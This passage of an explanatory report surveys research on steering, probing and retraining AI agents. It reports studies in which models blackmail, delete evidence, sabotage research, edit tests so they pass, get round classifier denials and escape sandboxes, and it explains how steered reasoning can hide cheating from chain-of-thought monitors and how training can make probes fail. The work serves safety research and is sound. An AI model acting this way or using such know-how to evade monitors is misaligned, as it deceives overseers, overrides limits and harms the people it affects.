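The developer could also steer only when a probe fires. For example, they could run a probe for upcoming test edits on every token and subtract the vector whenever the predicted probability exceeded 80%. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026), which steers agents in a team to keep to their roles, explains that a vector applied everywhere may interfere with behaviour that needs no correction. It also describes earlier work in which a probe for truthfulness adjusted the strength of the steering.

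The software can also measure the projection and add only what is missing. In the worked example, if the target is 5 and the projection is 2, it adds 3v. If the projection is already 5, it adds nothing, whereas a fixed push of 3v would raise it to 8. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate version of this to steer robots. The method predicts how a push at one layer will affect later layers, and penalises both missing the target and pushing hard.

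### Making a model less aware of tests

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 invented scenarios where it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. It never did, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that it suspected a test. Steering could help show whether it behaved well because it recognised the tests.

Anthropic collected 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts. The researchers pushed the activations away from each direction in turn and ran the scenarios again.

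Steering along any of the 14 directions made the model voice suspicion less often. Some directions also made it misbehave, in up to 8–9% of scenarios, though for most the rate was 5% or lower. With 100 scenarios, an observed rate of 8% is consistent with a true rate of roughly 4% to 15%, and the highest of 14 results probably overstates that direction's effect. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

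As a control, the researchers pushed along ten random features with the same strength. The model voiced less suspicion, but the reduction was smaller and the model never misbehaved, so a disturbance of that size isn't enough to cause misconduct. The control is good for the ten chosen features but weaker for the four vectors from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not adjust those to the same size.

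One of those four produced the most striking example. The model played an assistant that had shared a company's techniques with students, and before an inspection it had a chance to delete the files that proved this. Without steering, it refused and didn't mention a test. When the researchers pushed its activations away from a direction that represents being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files, without writing any reasoning about the deletion. An unspoken suspicion that it was being tested may have kept the unsteered model from deleting them. But Anthropic also considers it possible that the steering damaged the model's reasoning, so that it took every available action without thinking about the consequences.

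The effect varied between tests. Without steering, the model voiced suspicion in all 50 scenarios about sabotaging research and never committed sabotage. With steering, it committed sabotage in a few percent of them, which is only one or a few cases. In a test of financial crime, the model did not misbehave with or without steering. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and some forms of steering made it misbehave more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that the final model's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that training also improved it in other ways.

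Anthropic also tried steering in 50 longer exercises, in which a second model simulated the users and environment. Steering the model away from "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of misconduct. In one exercise, the steered model trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE", and wrote that it was "explicitly violating the data governance policy". Mostly, the model became more willing to follow harmful instructions and give in to temptation, but it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

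### Is it the awareness or something else?

A steering vector for test recognition could also represent something else, such as a tendency to refuse. Removing the vector would then make the model behave worse even if recognising tests had no effect on its behaviour. Anthropic can't rule this out for Sonnet 4.5, but considers it less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour.

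*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* tested a steering vector built from 16 pairs of evaluation and deployment prompts. On 176 tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, steering reduced the model's refusals from 31.0% to 23.1% and its statements about being tested from 14.0% to 11.0%. The vector apparently changed refusal at least as much as it changed awareness. Adjusting selected neurons (individual units in the network) suppressed the statements about being tested far more, at a similar refusal rate.

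*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) both suppressed and increased Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B's awareness of being tested. Suppressing it barely changed the model's self-preservation score, but there may have been little awareness to suppress, since phrases about being tested appeared in only 0.8% of unsteered outputs. Increasing it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%, which suggests that the score would be lower if the model recognised the test more often.

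This problem remains in newer models. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that suppressing the representations in Claude Mythos Preview again increased misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of tests significantly more often than earlier models. Steering is therefore a useful check when a model recognises a test, but it can't show exactly how the model would have behaved if it had believed the situation was real.

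### Desperation and calm

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) looked for directions that might drive misconduct more generally. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions, and derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories. To check that the vectors tracked more than emotional words, they gave the model messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, changing only the dose. As the dose became more dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the reply and the "calm" vector became less active. Anthropic says this doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

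One of their experiments, which resembles the delivery-date case, uses programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution can meet, though a solution that exploits the tests can pass. In one task, the model had to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed, peaked when it considered cheating, and subsided after the cheat passed the tests.

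The researchers tested whether this pattern affected the model's choices by steering with it. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating across a set of such tasks, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. These opposite effects are good evidence that the vector's direction matters and that the model isn't merely reacting to having its activations disturbed.

The blackmail test described earlier gave the same result. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding "desperate" to the model's activations raised this rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" produced extreme replies such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL."

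Other emotions had less obvious effects. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, perhaps because the model hesitated less. A moderate amount of "anger" also increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, so it had no secret left to threaten to reveal. A developer who measured only the blackmail rate could mistake that drop in blackmail for an improvement.

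Steering also changed how visible the pressure was. Reducing "calm" led the model to write outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." while it cheated. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. A monitor that checked the chain of thought for signs of panic would miss those cases.

The agent in the delivery-date example also edited the test after several failed repairs. The developer could measure the "desperate" vector after each failure, then resample from step 41 with the "calm" vector added. Fewer test edits would suggest that something like pressure contributed. They wouldn't prove it, because "calm" might make the agent more careful in general.

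### Does understanding help to find the right place to push?

Knowing where a model represents something doesn't always help people change it. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that locating a fact inside a model didn't predict the best place to edit that fact.

A direction that reveals a decision may not control it, as with the gambling prompts described earlier. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports another case in Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed about two-thirds of the time on one prompt. The decision could be read from the activations, but pushing along its direction with the standard methods had little success in changing it. Pushing along a "desperate versus calm" direction did raise and lower the blackmail rate. One possible reason is that the decision direction records a choice already made elsewhere in the model, while the emotional direction influences that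 choice.

Hong and colleagues had more success predicting which models they could steer. They studied three robot models that choose actions and predict future images, and compared their activations on clean inputs with those on inputs disturbed by noise or a moved camera. A simple linear boundary often separated the two sets of activations in two of the models, but mostly didn't in the third, LingBot-VA. As the researchers expected, steering worked well on the first two models and poorly on LingBot-VA. Together with the blackmail result, this suggests that linear separation helps steering but isn't enough to make it work.

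Knowing what a feature affects may help more. In the May 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner give the example of two features that are both active on the word "green". When they asked a model the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer. That feature feeds into later features for naming colours, including one for writing the word "green". The second feeds into features for the codes that represent colours in software, and suppressing it changed the answer only when the question asked for the code for green.

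They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features from most to least likely to be that one:

score = (rank − 1) / (number of features − 1)

In this small test, a perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.446 when given the text that activated each feature and the words the feature promoted. When also given the later features that each feature connects to, it improved modestly to 0.355. In a group of four, that would move the right feature from an average position of about 2.3 to about 2.1.

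The researchers also compared several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, which normally recognises the blackmail test and refuses. Only one feature had connections suggesting that it was involved in acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it. Steering with that feature made the model blackmail, and steering with the others did not. A developer with dozens of candidate features could use such connections to decide which to test first, but would still have to test them.

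### Comparisons with prompting

A developer who wants a calmer agent could ask for calm in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering and fine-tuning on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with sparse autoencoder features wasn't competitive.

In this benchmark, a model has to follow an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem, while including a concept such as baseball. A grader gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for fluent English, for following the instruction and for including the concept, then takes the harmonic mean:

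score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

A reply that gets 2, 2 and 1 points in the three categories scores 1.5 overall, but a zero in any category makes the overall score zero. Steering can therefore fail if the change to the activations is too weak to make the reply mention baseball, or so strong that the reply is no longer in good English.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that *AxBench* was unfair to sparse autoencoders because it relied on feature labels written by language models, so the features may not have represented the intended concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to tags that people had given Stack Exchange questions, and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. Their features came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting.

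Jørgensen and Hansen note that developers train models to follow requests like the one to include baseball. The agent in the delivery-date example had also been told to leave the test files alone, but it edited one anyway. *AxBench* doesn't show which method works better when an agent has already ignored an instruction or no longer has it in its context.

Prompts may also be a poor way to change some properties. Telling a model that it isn't being tested could make it more suspicious. Hong and colleagues found that their feedback method worked better than prompting when a robot had to cope with a moved camera, a different starting position or a noisy image, and it's hard to see what instruction would help with a noisy image.

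However, steering can work less well when vectors are applied to different tasks or combined. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors for writing traits. When the researchers applied vectors built from prompts about style to summaries and emails, the traits became significantly weaker. As they combined more vectors, up to four, the model expressed the traits less well and its text became less coherent. A developer can write a one-sentence prompt asking an agent to be calm, honest and concise, but would probably need several vectors to steer it toward all three.

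Users also can't tell from the text that a model is being steered. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news article about the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic initially used methods including steering vectors to make the model less useful for requests about building highly capable AI. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card, but the model didn't notify users when it happened, so a user who got a poor answer could have blamed the prompt or the model's ability. Anthropic has since changed the policy.

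### Steering a choice of tool

For an agent, steering has to change actions as well as words. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested whether it could change which tool a model calls. They averaged the model's activations over two or three requests for each tool, such as checking the weather or scheduling a meeting, then subtracted one tool's average from a second tool's. Adding this difference to the model's activations before it replied could make it call the second tool when the user's request needed the first.

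The experiment covered all 210 ordered pairs from a list of 15 tools. In eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering produced the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs, and random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three pairs. This is strong evidence that steering can control a single call, though the new tool usually didn't suit the request. The experiment did not test whether steering could correct mistakes.

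Adding the vector in the last layer did little more than make the first token of a tool's name more likely. Steering couldn't switch between the four tools whose names started with "get". But in the middle layers of the three models studied in depth, the vector switched more calls than a push that only raised the name's score, so the vector there seems to encode part of the choice itself.

Steering was less reliable in realistic settings. In stored customer-service conversations from a benchmark called τ-bench, it switched 31% to 43% of individual calls to the chosen tool. With 150 tools to choose from, the rate for the three models was 20% to 25%. Attempts to control a value that the model passes to a tool failed. This matters because the same delete command can remove a temporary file or the only copy of someone's work, depending on that value.

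The researchers also used the averages to infer which tool a request needed, and replaced the agent's own choice with the inferred tool on 20 live airline tasks. Success rates changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points, depending on the model. With only 20 tasks, each task is worth five points and none of the changes was statistically significant, but there was no sign that the method helped. The averages look more promising as a way to flag likely errors. Calls were more likely to be wrong when a request was about equally close to two tools, so the harness could ask the user before carrying out those calls.

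### What happens over many steps

Small side effects can add up over a run. The push that corrected most of the web agent's invented buttons also spoiled 7% of its valid actions. If that happened independently at each step, a run of 40 otherwise valid actions would have about a 95% chance of at least one spoiled action. If a probe limited the push to 5% of those steps, and the push still spoiled 7% of the actions it affected, the chance would fall to about 13%. Some spoiled actions do little harm because the agent can try again, but others can't be undone.

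Side effects may also appear in behaviour that the developer isn't measuring. *STR* (2026) describes efforts to prevent two of them. Steering a model to be more useful can weaken its safety, and steering it to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too. The paper also cites research on how steering one behaviour affects others, across 67 behaviours and three models.

Choosing when to steer an agent is harder in a long run. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) studied this by inserting messages into an agent's context rather than changing its activations. The researchers replayed a recorded run up to some step, added the message and let the agent finish. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, every method they tried lowered the average score on runs that had originally succeeded. Some of that loss could be chance, because an agent restarted in the middle of a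 successful run may fail even without a message. They also found that the best signals for predicting a failed run weren't the best for finding the step that needed help. A probe that predicts failure well could therefore trigger steering at the wrong step.

Long runs are also hard to label when building the vector, because an agent may do many sensible things before it fails. For robots, *RoboIRS* (2026) collects up to ten successful and ten failed runs of each task. It labels a failed run as a failure only from the moment the robot's hand leaves the region that the successful runs passed through. Coding agents have no such region, because two good repairs may use different files and commands. A developer could instead use resampling to find and label the steps after which the agent's chance of success drops.

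Steering can also have lasting effects after a developer switches it off, because the agent continues to read what it wrote while steered. Steering with "calm" at step 35 might lead the agent to write a better diagnosis that helps it at step 60, or a mistaken one that it keeps building on. After compaction, only some of this text may remain. A vector built from short prompts may also affect a model's activations differently once the model has been working for hours.

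The evidence on steering agents is thin. Most experiments measured one reply or one tool call. Those with longer tasks, such as Anthropic's audits of Sonnet 4.5, mainly looked for misconduct, and they don't establish whether a language-model agent completes long coding or web tasks as well with steering as without it. Testing this would require running the same tasks with the steering vector, with a random vector of equal size, and with no steering, then counting both misconduct and completed tasks.

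## How can an explanation guide changes to instructions, oversight and training?

Many developers can't steer an agent's activations because they use its model through a company that keeps the parameters private. They can still change what the agent reads and which actions the harness carries out. Companies that train models can also change what those models learn.

The cause of a bad action determines which change will help. Suppose the function in the delivery-date case depends on a calendar file that the agent isn't allowed to open. Restating the rule about tests would still leave the agent with no acceptable way to finish, so the developer should also tell it that it may stop and report a failing test. Clearer wording was enough in the shutdown experiment, while Anthropic's internal research model needed a command for giving up. If the agent learned a bad habit in training, the developer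 should change the training.

### Blocking an action and giving the reason

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks proposed actions before the harness carries them out. If the classifier denies an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the software asks the user whether to approve the action.

Anthropic ran this classifier on the recorded break-ins, and it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a denial, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action by another route and was denied again. This fits the earlier diagnoses. A denial corrected Opus 4.7's assumption that it had permission, but Mythos 5 was determined to finish its task, so a denial only closed off one way of doing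 it.

The internal research model rarely tried to continue after a denial, but the classifier would have denied only 7% of its actions. Anthropic suspects that the run looked too much like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier is instructed to allow.

### Correcting an agent during a run

People can also intervene directly. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five developers who built teams of agents. They had to read logs of 50 to 100 or more messages to find a mistake, then restart the whole task to test a fix.

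The researchers built a tool, AGDebugger, to avoid the restart. It saves every agent's state before each message, so a user can pause the team, go back to an earlier message, rewrite it and let the agents continue from there. The restored state is only approximate. For a web-browsing agent, for example, the tool restores the page's address and scroll position, but not everything the website was doing.

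Six people first looked for errors in two failed runs, using AGDebugger for one and a simpler version without resets for the other. Five preferred AGDebugger, but participants described the errors equally well with both versions. On average, they spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they tried an edit.

The researchers then gave eight new participants a list of the errors the first group had found, and half an hour to get a team of agents to the right answer. Even with the list, only two succeeded. In one task, the agents had to find how many times a particular baseball player batted in 1977. They had found the right web page but misread its table, and their instructions left out the step of sorting it.

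Fourteen of the participants' 24 edits made an instruction more specific. Some failed because participants didn't know what an agent could do. The browsing agent handled one step per instruction, so it couldn't follow a reasonable request to visit three websites. Other edits had no visible effect, and one participant ended up writing "DO NOT GIVE ME A SUMMARY OF THE WHOLE PAGE". Both successful participants had edited messages near the start of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that later edits have less influence because the context already contains so much other text.

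The study had eight participants and no comparison group, so it can't establish how much the tool helps. Today's agents would also need less help with such tasks. The study does show that people can like a debugging tool without finding errors any better. Barez's 2026 research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes judging explanations by whether they help experts notice mistakes and whether the resulting corrections work. Few studies of agents have measured either outcome.

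The developer also needs to test a rewritten message over repeated runs, since one success may be luck. Even if the edit works, it fixes only the run in which the original message appeared. If the same mistake keeps recurring, the developer has to look for its cause in the standing instructions or in training.

### The search for the origin of Mythos 5's bias

Anthropic investigated why Mythos 5 had reasoned its way to convenient conclusions during the package incident. It wrote 12 simulated scenarios that tempt a model to explain away either a rule or evidence that its target is real. It ran each scenario five times per model, and another model scored the bias from 1 (best) to 10.

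Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most older models, from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8, averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, but Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged 1.7 and 1.6. By this measure Mythos 5 was slightly less biased than Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, although it did much worse than either in the simulated version of the package incident. Either the score doesn't measure something important about the incident, or bias only partly explains Mythos 5's behaviour.

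The researchers also searched the reinforcement learning records. If training had rewarded biased reasoning, it should have become more common during training. In Mythos 5's training, a classifier found mild forms of it in 3.4% of attempts early on, 1.7% midway and 2.0% near the end. In the most common form, the model noticed that it was breaking a rule but argued that the tests wouldn't check for this.

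Behaviour closer to the incident appeared in about 0.025% of attempts, mostly in tasks that used mock websites. Some of these tasks were broken and had no permitted solution. The model guessed passwords or submitted invented personal details, and called this acceptable because nothing was real, which was true of the websites. Anthropic suspects that so much practice in simulations may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. But this behaviour also became less common during Mythos 5's training.

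Anthropic therefore found no single cause. The falling rates are evidence against the simple explanation that training kept rewarding the excuse, but they don't rule out that training contributed. The classifier could find only reasoning the model wrote down, and the tendency may have come from an earlier stage.

The evidence for a remedy is better. Anthropic had prepared a few "alignment environments", training tasks that teach a model to respect limits. In one kind, developers take an ordinary task, make it impossible for a legitimate reason, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic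 released it.

Later, the researchers went back to a copy saved midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with a larger set of alignment environments:

| Version | Average bias score |
|---|---|
| Copy saved midway through training | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
| The same copy, trained with more alignment environments | 2.8 |

Anthropic now thinks leaving out the environments was a mistake. The comparison is good evidence that the environments reduce bias, at least in simulated tests. It doesn't explain where the bias came from, because the saved copy was already biased.

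Broken training tasks may have contributed to Mythos 5's recklessness. Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its graders. In a simulation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight released models never did. Anthropic suspects that such exploits also explain why some models try to escape their sandboxes more than others, but it hasn't confirmed this.

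### Training on reasons

Anthropic did settle on a main cause for an earlier problem, the blackmail by Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three possible causes. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have spread from other training, or the safety training might not have covered situations like the one that led to the blackmail. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools.

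They favour the third explanation, that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as this explanation predicts. Further reinforcement learning also made the models they tested behave better, which is hard to reconcile with the other two explanations.

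To reduce misconduct, the researchers first fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to do something unethical in similar situations. This lowered the rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with added instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant still declined every time, but now tended to give ethical reasons. Training on these responses lowered the rate to about 3%.

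A dataset of advice worked better still. In each example, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant, which has no tools and faces no temptation itself, helps them think it through. With 3 million tokens of this data, the model did about as well as with 85 million tokens of the scenarios that resembled the tests, and better on a broader check of its behaviour.

The reasons may not be the only cause of the improvement. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it.

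Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI. In the best case, this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. They don't know exactly which features of the stories matter.

A model that passes the old tests can still fail elsewhere. After training on scenarios like the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations. A later study on Anthropic's alignment blog described new problems in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

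### Adding the bad trait during training

Developers sometimes know that their training data will teach a model an unwanted trait but can't clean the data. Two methods protect the model by inducing the trait from outside during training, then removing that outside influence.

One of them uses a persona vector, a steering vector for a character trait such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Researchers build it like other steering vectors, from a model's activations while it gives answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite. In preventative steering, they add the vector at one layer throughout training and remove it when people use the model. The usual explanation, given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is that a model normally has to shift its activations towards sycophancy to imitate sycophantic answers,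 but the vector already provides that shift, so training changes the parameters less to produce it.

The other method, inoculation prompting, uses written instructions. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and then tested the model without it, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

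Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. In ordinary training, the push to raise the next token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. In a simplified example, if the instruction raises p for a Spanish word from 1% to 90%, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.10. The model would then learn much less about speaking Spanish when nobody has asked for it.

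They also tried this on data that makes models broadly malicious, such as insecure code. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad malice, but the models still wrote insecure code. A developer worried about test edits would therefore need an instruction about editing tests, because a general one might leave that habit in place.

A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, reports a similar result for style. Their model learned to be playful from answers that were both playful and brief, but picked up almost none of the brevity. The instruction has to bring out the trait, but *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often failed to do so for harmful traits, possibly because the model refused. Asking it to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. Prompts can also still bring out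 the trait after inoculation. Tan and colleagues' models became broadly malicious under some prompts, including "You write insecure code".

### How the two methods compare

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on "evil" answers and had another model score its replies for evil from 0 to 100. To compare the methods fairly, they set the strength of each so that all of them weakened a harmless habit by about the same amount. The habit was writing in capitals, which the model could learn from the same kind of data.

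| Measure | No protection | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil after moderately evil data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Evil after extremely evil data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Text in capitals | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

Stronger settings blocked nearly all of the evil behavior, but they also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. So both methods can suppress things the developer wants the model to learn.

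The methods differed more when the model was already evil. After further training on extremely evil data, its score was 61 points lower with steering than without protection, while inoculation with a set of three prompts changed it by less than one point. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better in milder cases, but much worse than steering. Inoculating the next round of training may therefore do little for an agent that already has a bad habit.

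Grant and colleagues also examined the gradient, the signal the training software uses to change the model. Without protection, it pushed the activations further towards evil. Steering reversed that push, and inoculation brought it close to zero. But when they removed this part of the gradient, steering still gave some protection and inoculation worked as well as before, so the push is only part of the explanation. Steering could also make the evil answers harder for the model to predict, which doesn't fit the idea that steering simply makes the change the model would otherwise have to learn.

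Preventative steering can have side effects that ordinary ability tests miss. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on data that encourages hallucination, or confidently making things up. Steering hardly changed the models' scores on a general knowledge test. In Llama 3.1 8B, it also barely reduced hallucination, which was still 94.6% at the strongest setting. Yet the success rate of harmful requests to that model on the HarmBench benchmark fell from 61% to 22%.

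That side effect was welcome, but it may only have reversed damage that the hallucination data had done to the model's refusals. With a vector for sycophancy, the same model became slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests on HarmBench and slightly less likely on another benchmark. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so these small changes could be due to chance. A developer using the method would still need to test other behaviors besides the trait and the model's general ability.

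Most of this evidence comes from small models and short answers. It doesn't show how well either method would prevent bad habits that an agent learns over long runs.

### Should developers train on what they read inside a model?

Preventative steering changes activations during training but doesn't score the model on them. A developer could score an agent on its activations by lowering its reward whenever a probe detects that it is about to edit a test. The agent could then get more reward by leaving tests alone, or by editing them in a way the probe doesn't detect.

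Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on interpretability methods, because they need those methods to detect misbehavior. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* raises the more general worry that pressure to score well on such a method eventually makes the method less reliable. A grader that punishes any mention of cheating in the chain of thought creates the same problem.

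A very accurate probe can also be a bad training target. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, found a probe that could identify a small model's correct solutions to number puzzles almost perfectly. When they made the probe part of the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda replies that all training rewards some imperfect measure of what developers want. He argues that some goals may be easier to specify from activations, such as whether a model did the right thing for the right reason. He adds that interpretability includes many methods, so making one probe unreliable might leave other methods working. Nanda doesn't know whether companies should use model internals to train their most advanced models, and wants research to find out. A critic objects in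 the comments that companies will assume a useful technique is safe until someone proves otherwise.

How the probe enters training matters too. In the usual kind of reinforcement learning, the update is roughly

change in parameters ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log π(run)

where R is the reward, b is a typical reward, and the last term is the direction that makes the run more likely. The probe affects only the number R. As *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a review from July 2026, explains, the update therefore contains no direct instruction to rearrange activations so as to fool the probe. The model can still learn to write text that the probe scores well, for example by presenting a cheat as good engineering.

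Training can also change activations as a side effect, which can make existing probes unreliable. The review describes an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks. General probes for deception, which had been almost perfect, became little better than guessing or worse, even when no probe had been part of the reward. A new probe trained on those tasks still detected the cheating perfectly, so a probe can fail even though the information is still in the activations.

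*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen copy of the original model to reduce the risk. One set of probes flagged claims that Gemma 3 12B had probably invented, and the model then had to keep, withdraw or correct each one. A second set scored its response using the frozen copy's activations on the same text, so training could affect the score only by changing what the model wrote. The trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original, but that figure includes the effect of the probes that flagged its claims.

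According to the review, the probes still worked as monitors afterwards. Honesty was also an easy alternative in this case, since a model can usually admit that it doesn't know. Evasion may be more likely when the honest solution is hard to find, as it was for the agent at step 41. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, two Goodfire researchers agreed that their methods are immature and probably shouldn't be used on the most advanced models yet.

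According to the review, training on internal signals is acceptable if developers keep another measure that they never train on and that doesn't fail in the same way. They already have one for test edits, since comparing the test files before and after a run reveals any change the agent left in them. An independent check on a probe for the agent's motive would be much harder to find.

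## How can one tell whether an explanation is right?

Suppose the developer in the delivery-date example concludes that the agent changed Tuesday to Monday because it believed the test was out of date. But suppose the real cause was the agent's strong tendency to get tests passing by any means, and the remark at step 12 only gave it an excuse. The developer's explanation would be wrong, yet it could still pass several reasonable checks.

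### Five tests, from weak to strong

The weakest way to check an explanation is to ask whether it sounds plausible. It is plausible that the agent believed the test was out of date, because tests do go out of date and the agent wrote at step 12 that this one might be. But it is just as plausible that the agent has a tendency to get tests passing, so the developer can't use plausibility to choose between the two explanations.

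An explanation is better supported if several methods agree on it. The developer might read the chain of thought, question the agent afterwards and have a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describe the activations at step 41, and find that all three mention an outdated test. If each method were wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, all three would be wrong together only 0.8% of the time. But all three results may come from the remark at step 12. In that case the methods could be wrong together 20% of the time, and their agreement would add almost no evidence.

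A correct explanation should also predict what the agent does in new situations, but this helps only where rival explanations disagree. Suppose an agent edits a failing test, either because it thinks the test is out of date or because it is set on getting tests to pass. Both explanations predict that it will edit ten more tests that look out of date, so trying those won't show which is right. The developer should instead try a task where the specification clearly confirms the test and the bug is very hard to fix, because only an agent set on getting tests to pass would often edit that test.

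The developer should write the prediction down before seeing the result. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me* trained a small network to add three-digit numbers and found components that seemed to do particular jobs in the calculation. It then tested those explanations, without changing them, on examples that had not been used to find them, and some failed. For text descriptions of activations, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) adds another safeguard. It scores the predictions that a reader can make from the description alone, because a reader who also had the original text could predict well even if the description were poor.

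An intervention is a harder test. The developer could suppress a direction in the activations that represents an outdated test and see whether edits become rarer. But they could become rarer even if the explanation is wrong, because an agent that can no longer use the outdated test as an excuse might go back to repairing the function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a mechanism that passes a causal test may be only one of several behind the behaviour. The developer therefore also has to intervene on the rival cause, for example by telling the agent that hidden tests will decide its score. If the edits stop while the agent still calls the test outdated, the belief wasn't enough to cause them.

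The intervention also shouldn't contain the result it is meant to produce. In the rhyme experiment described earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues may have made the word "mouse" more likely just by writing it into the NLA's description. Their edit from "reward" to "penalty" is better evidence that a description had captured something the model used, because neither word is related to the odd numbers that Claude then chose.

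The strongest test of a method for explaining an agent's decisions is whether it can find a planted cause. For example, the developer could train two copies of the agent to edit tests for different reasons, then check whether the method can tell them apart. This tests the explanation of a past run only indirectly, because nobody can plant a cause in a run that has already happened.

### The hidden-goal game

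A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known flaw. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know the flaw try to find it.

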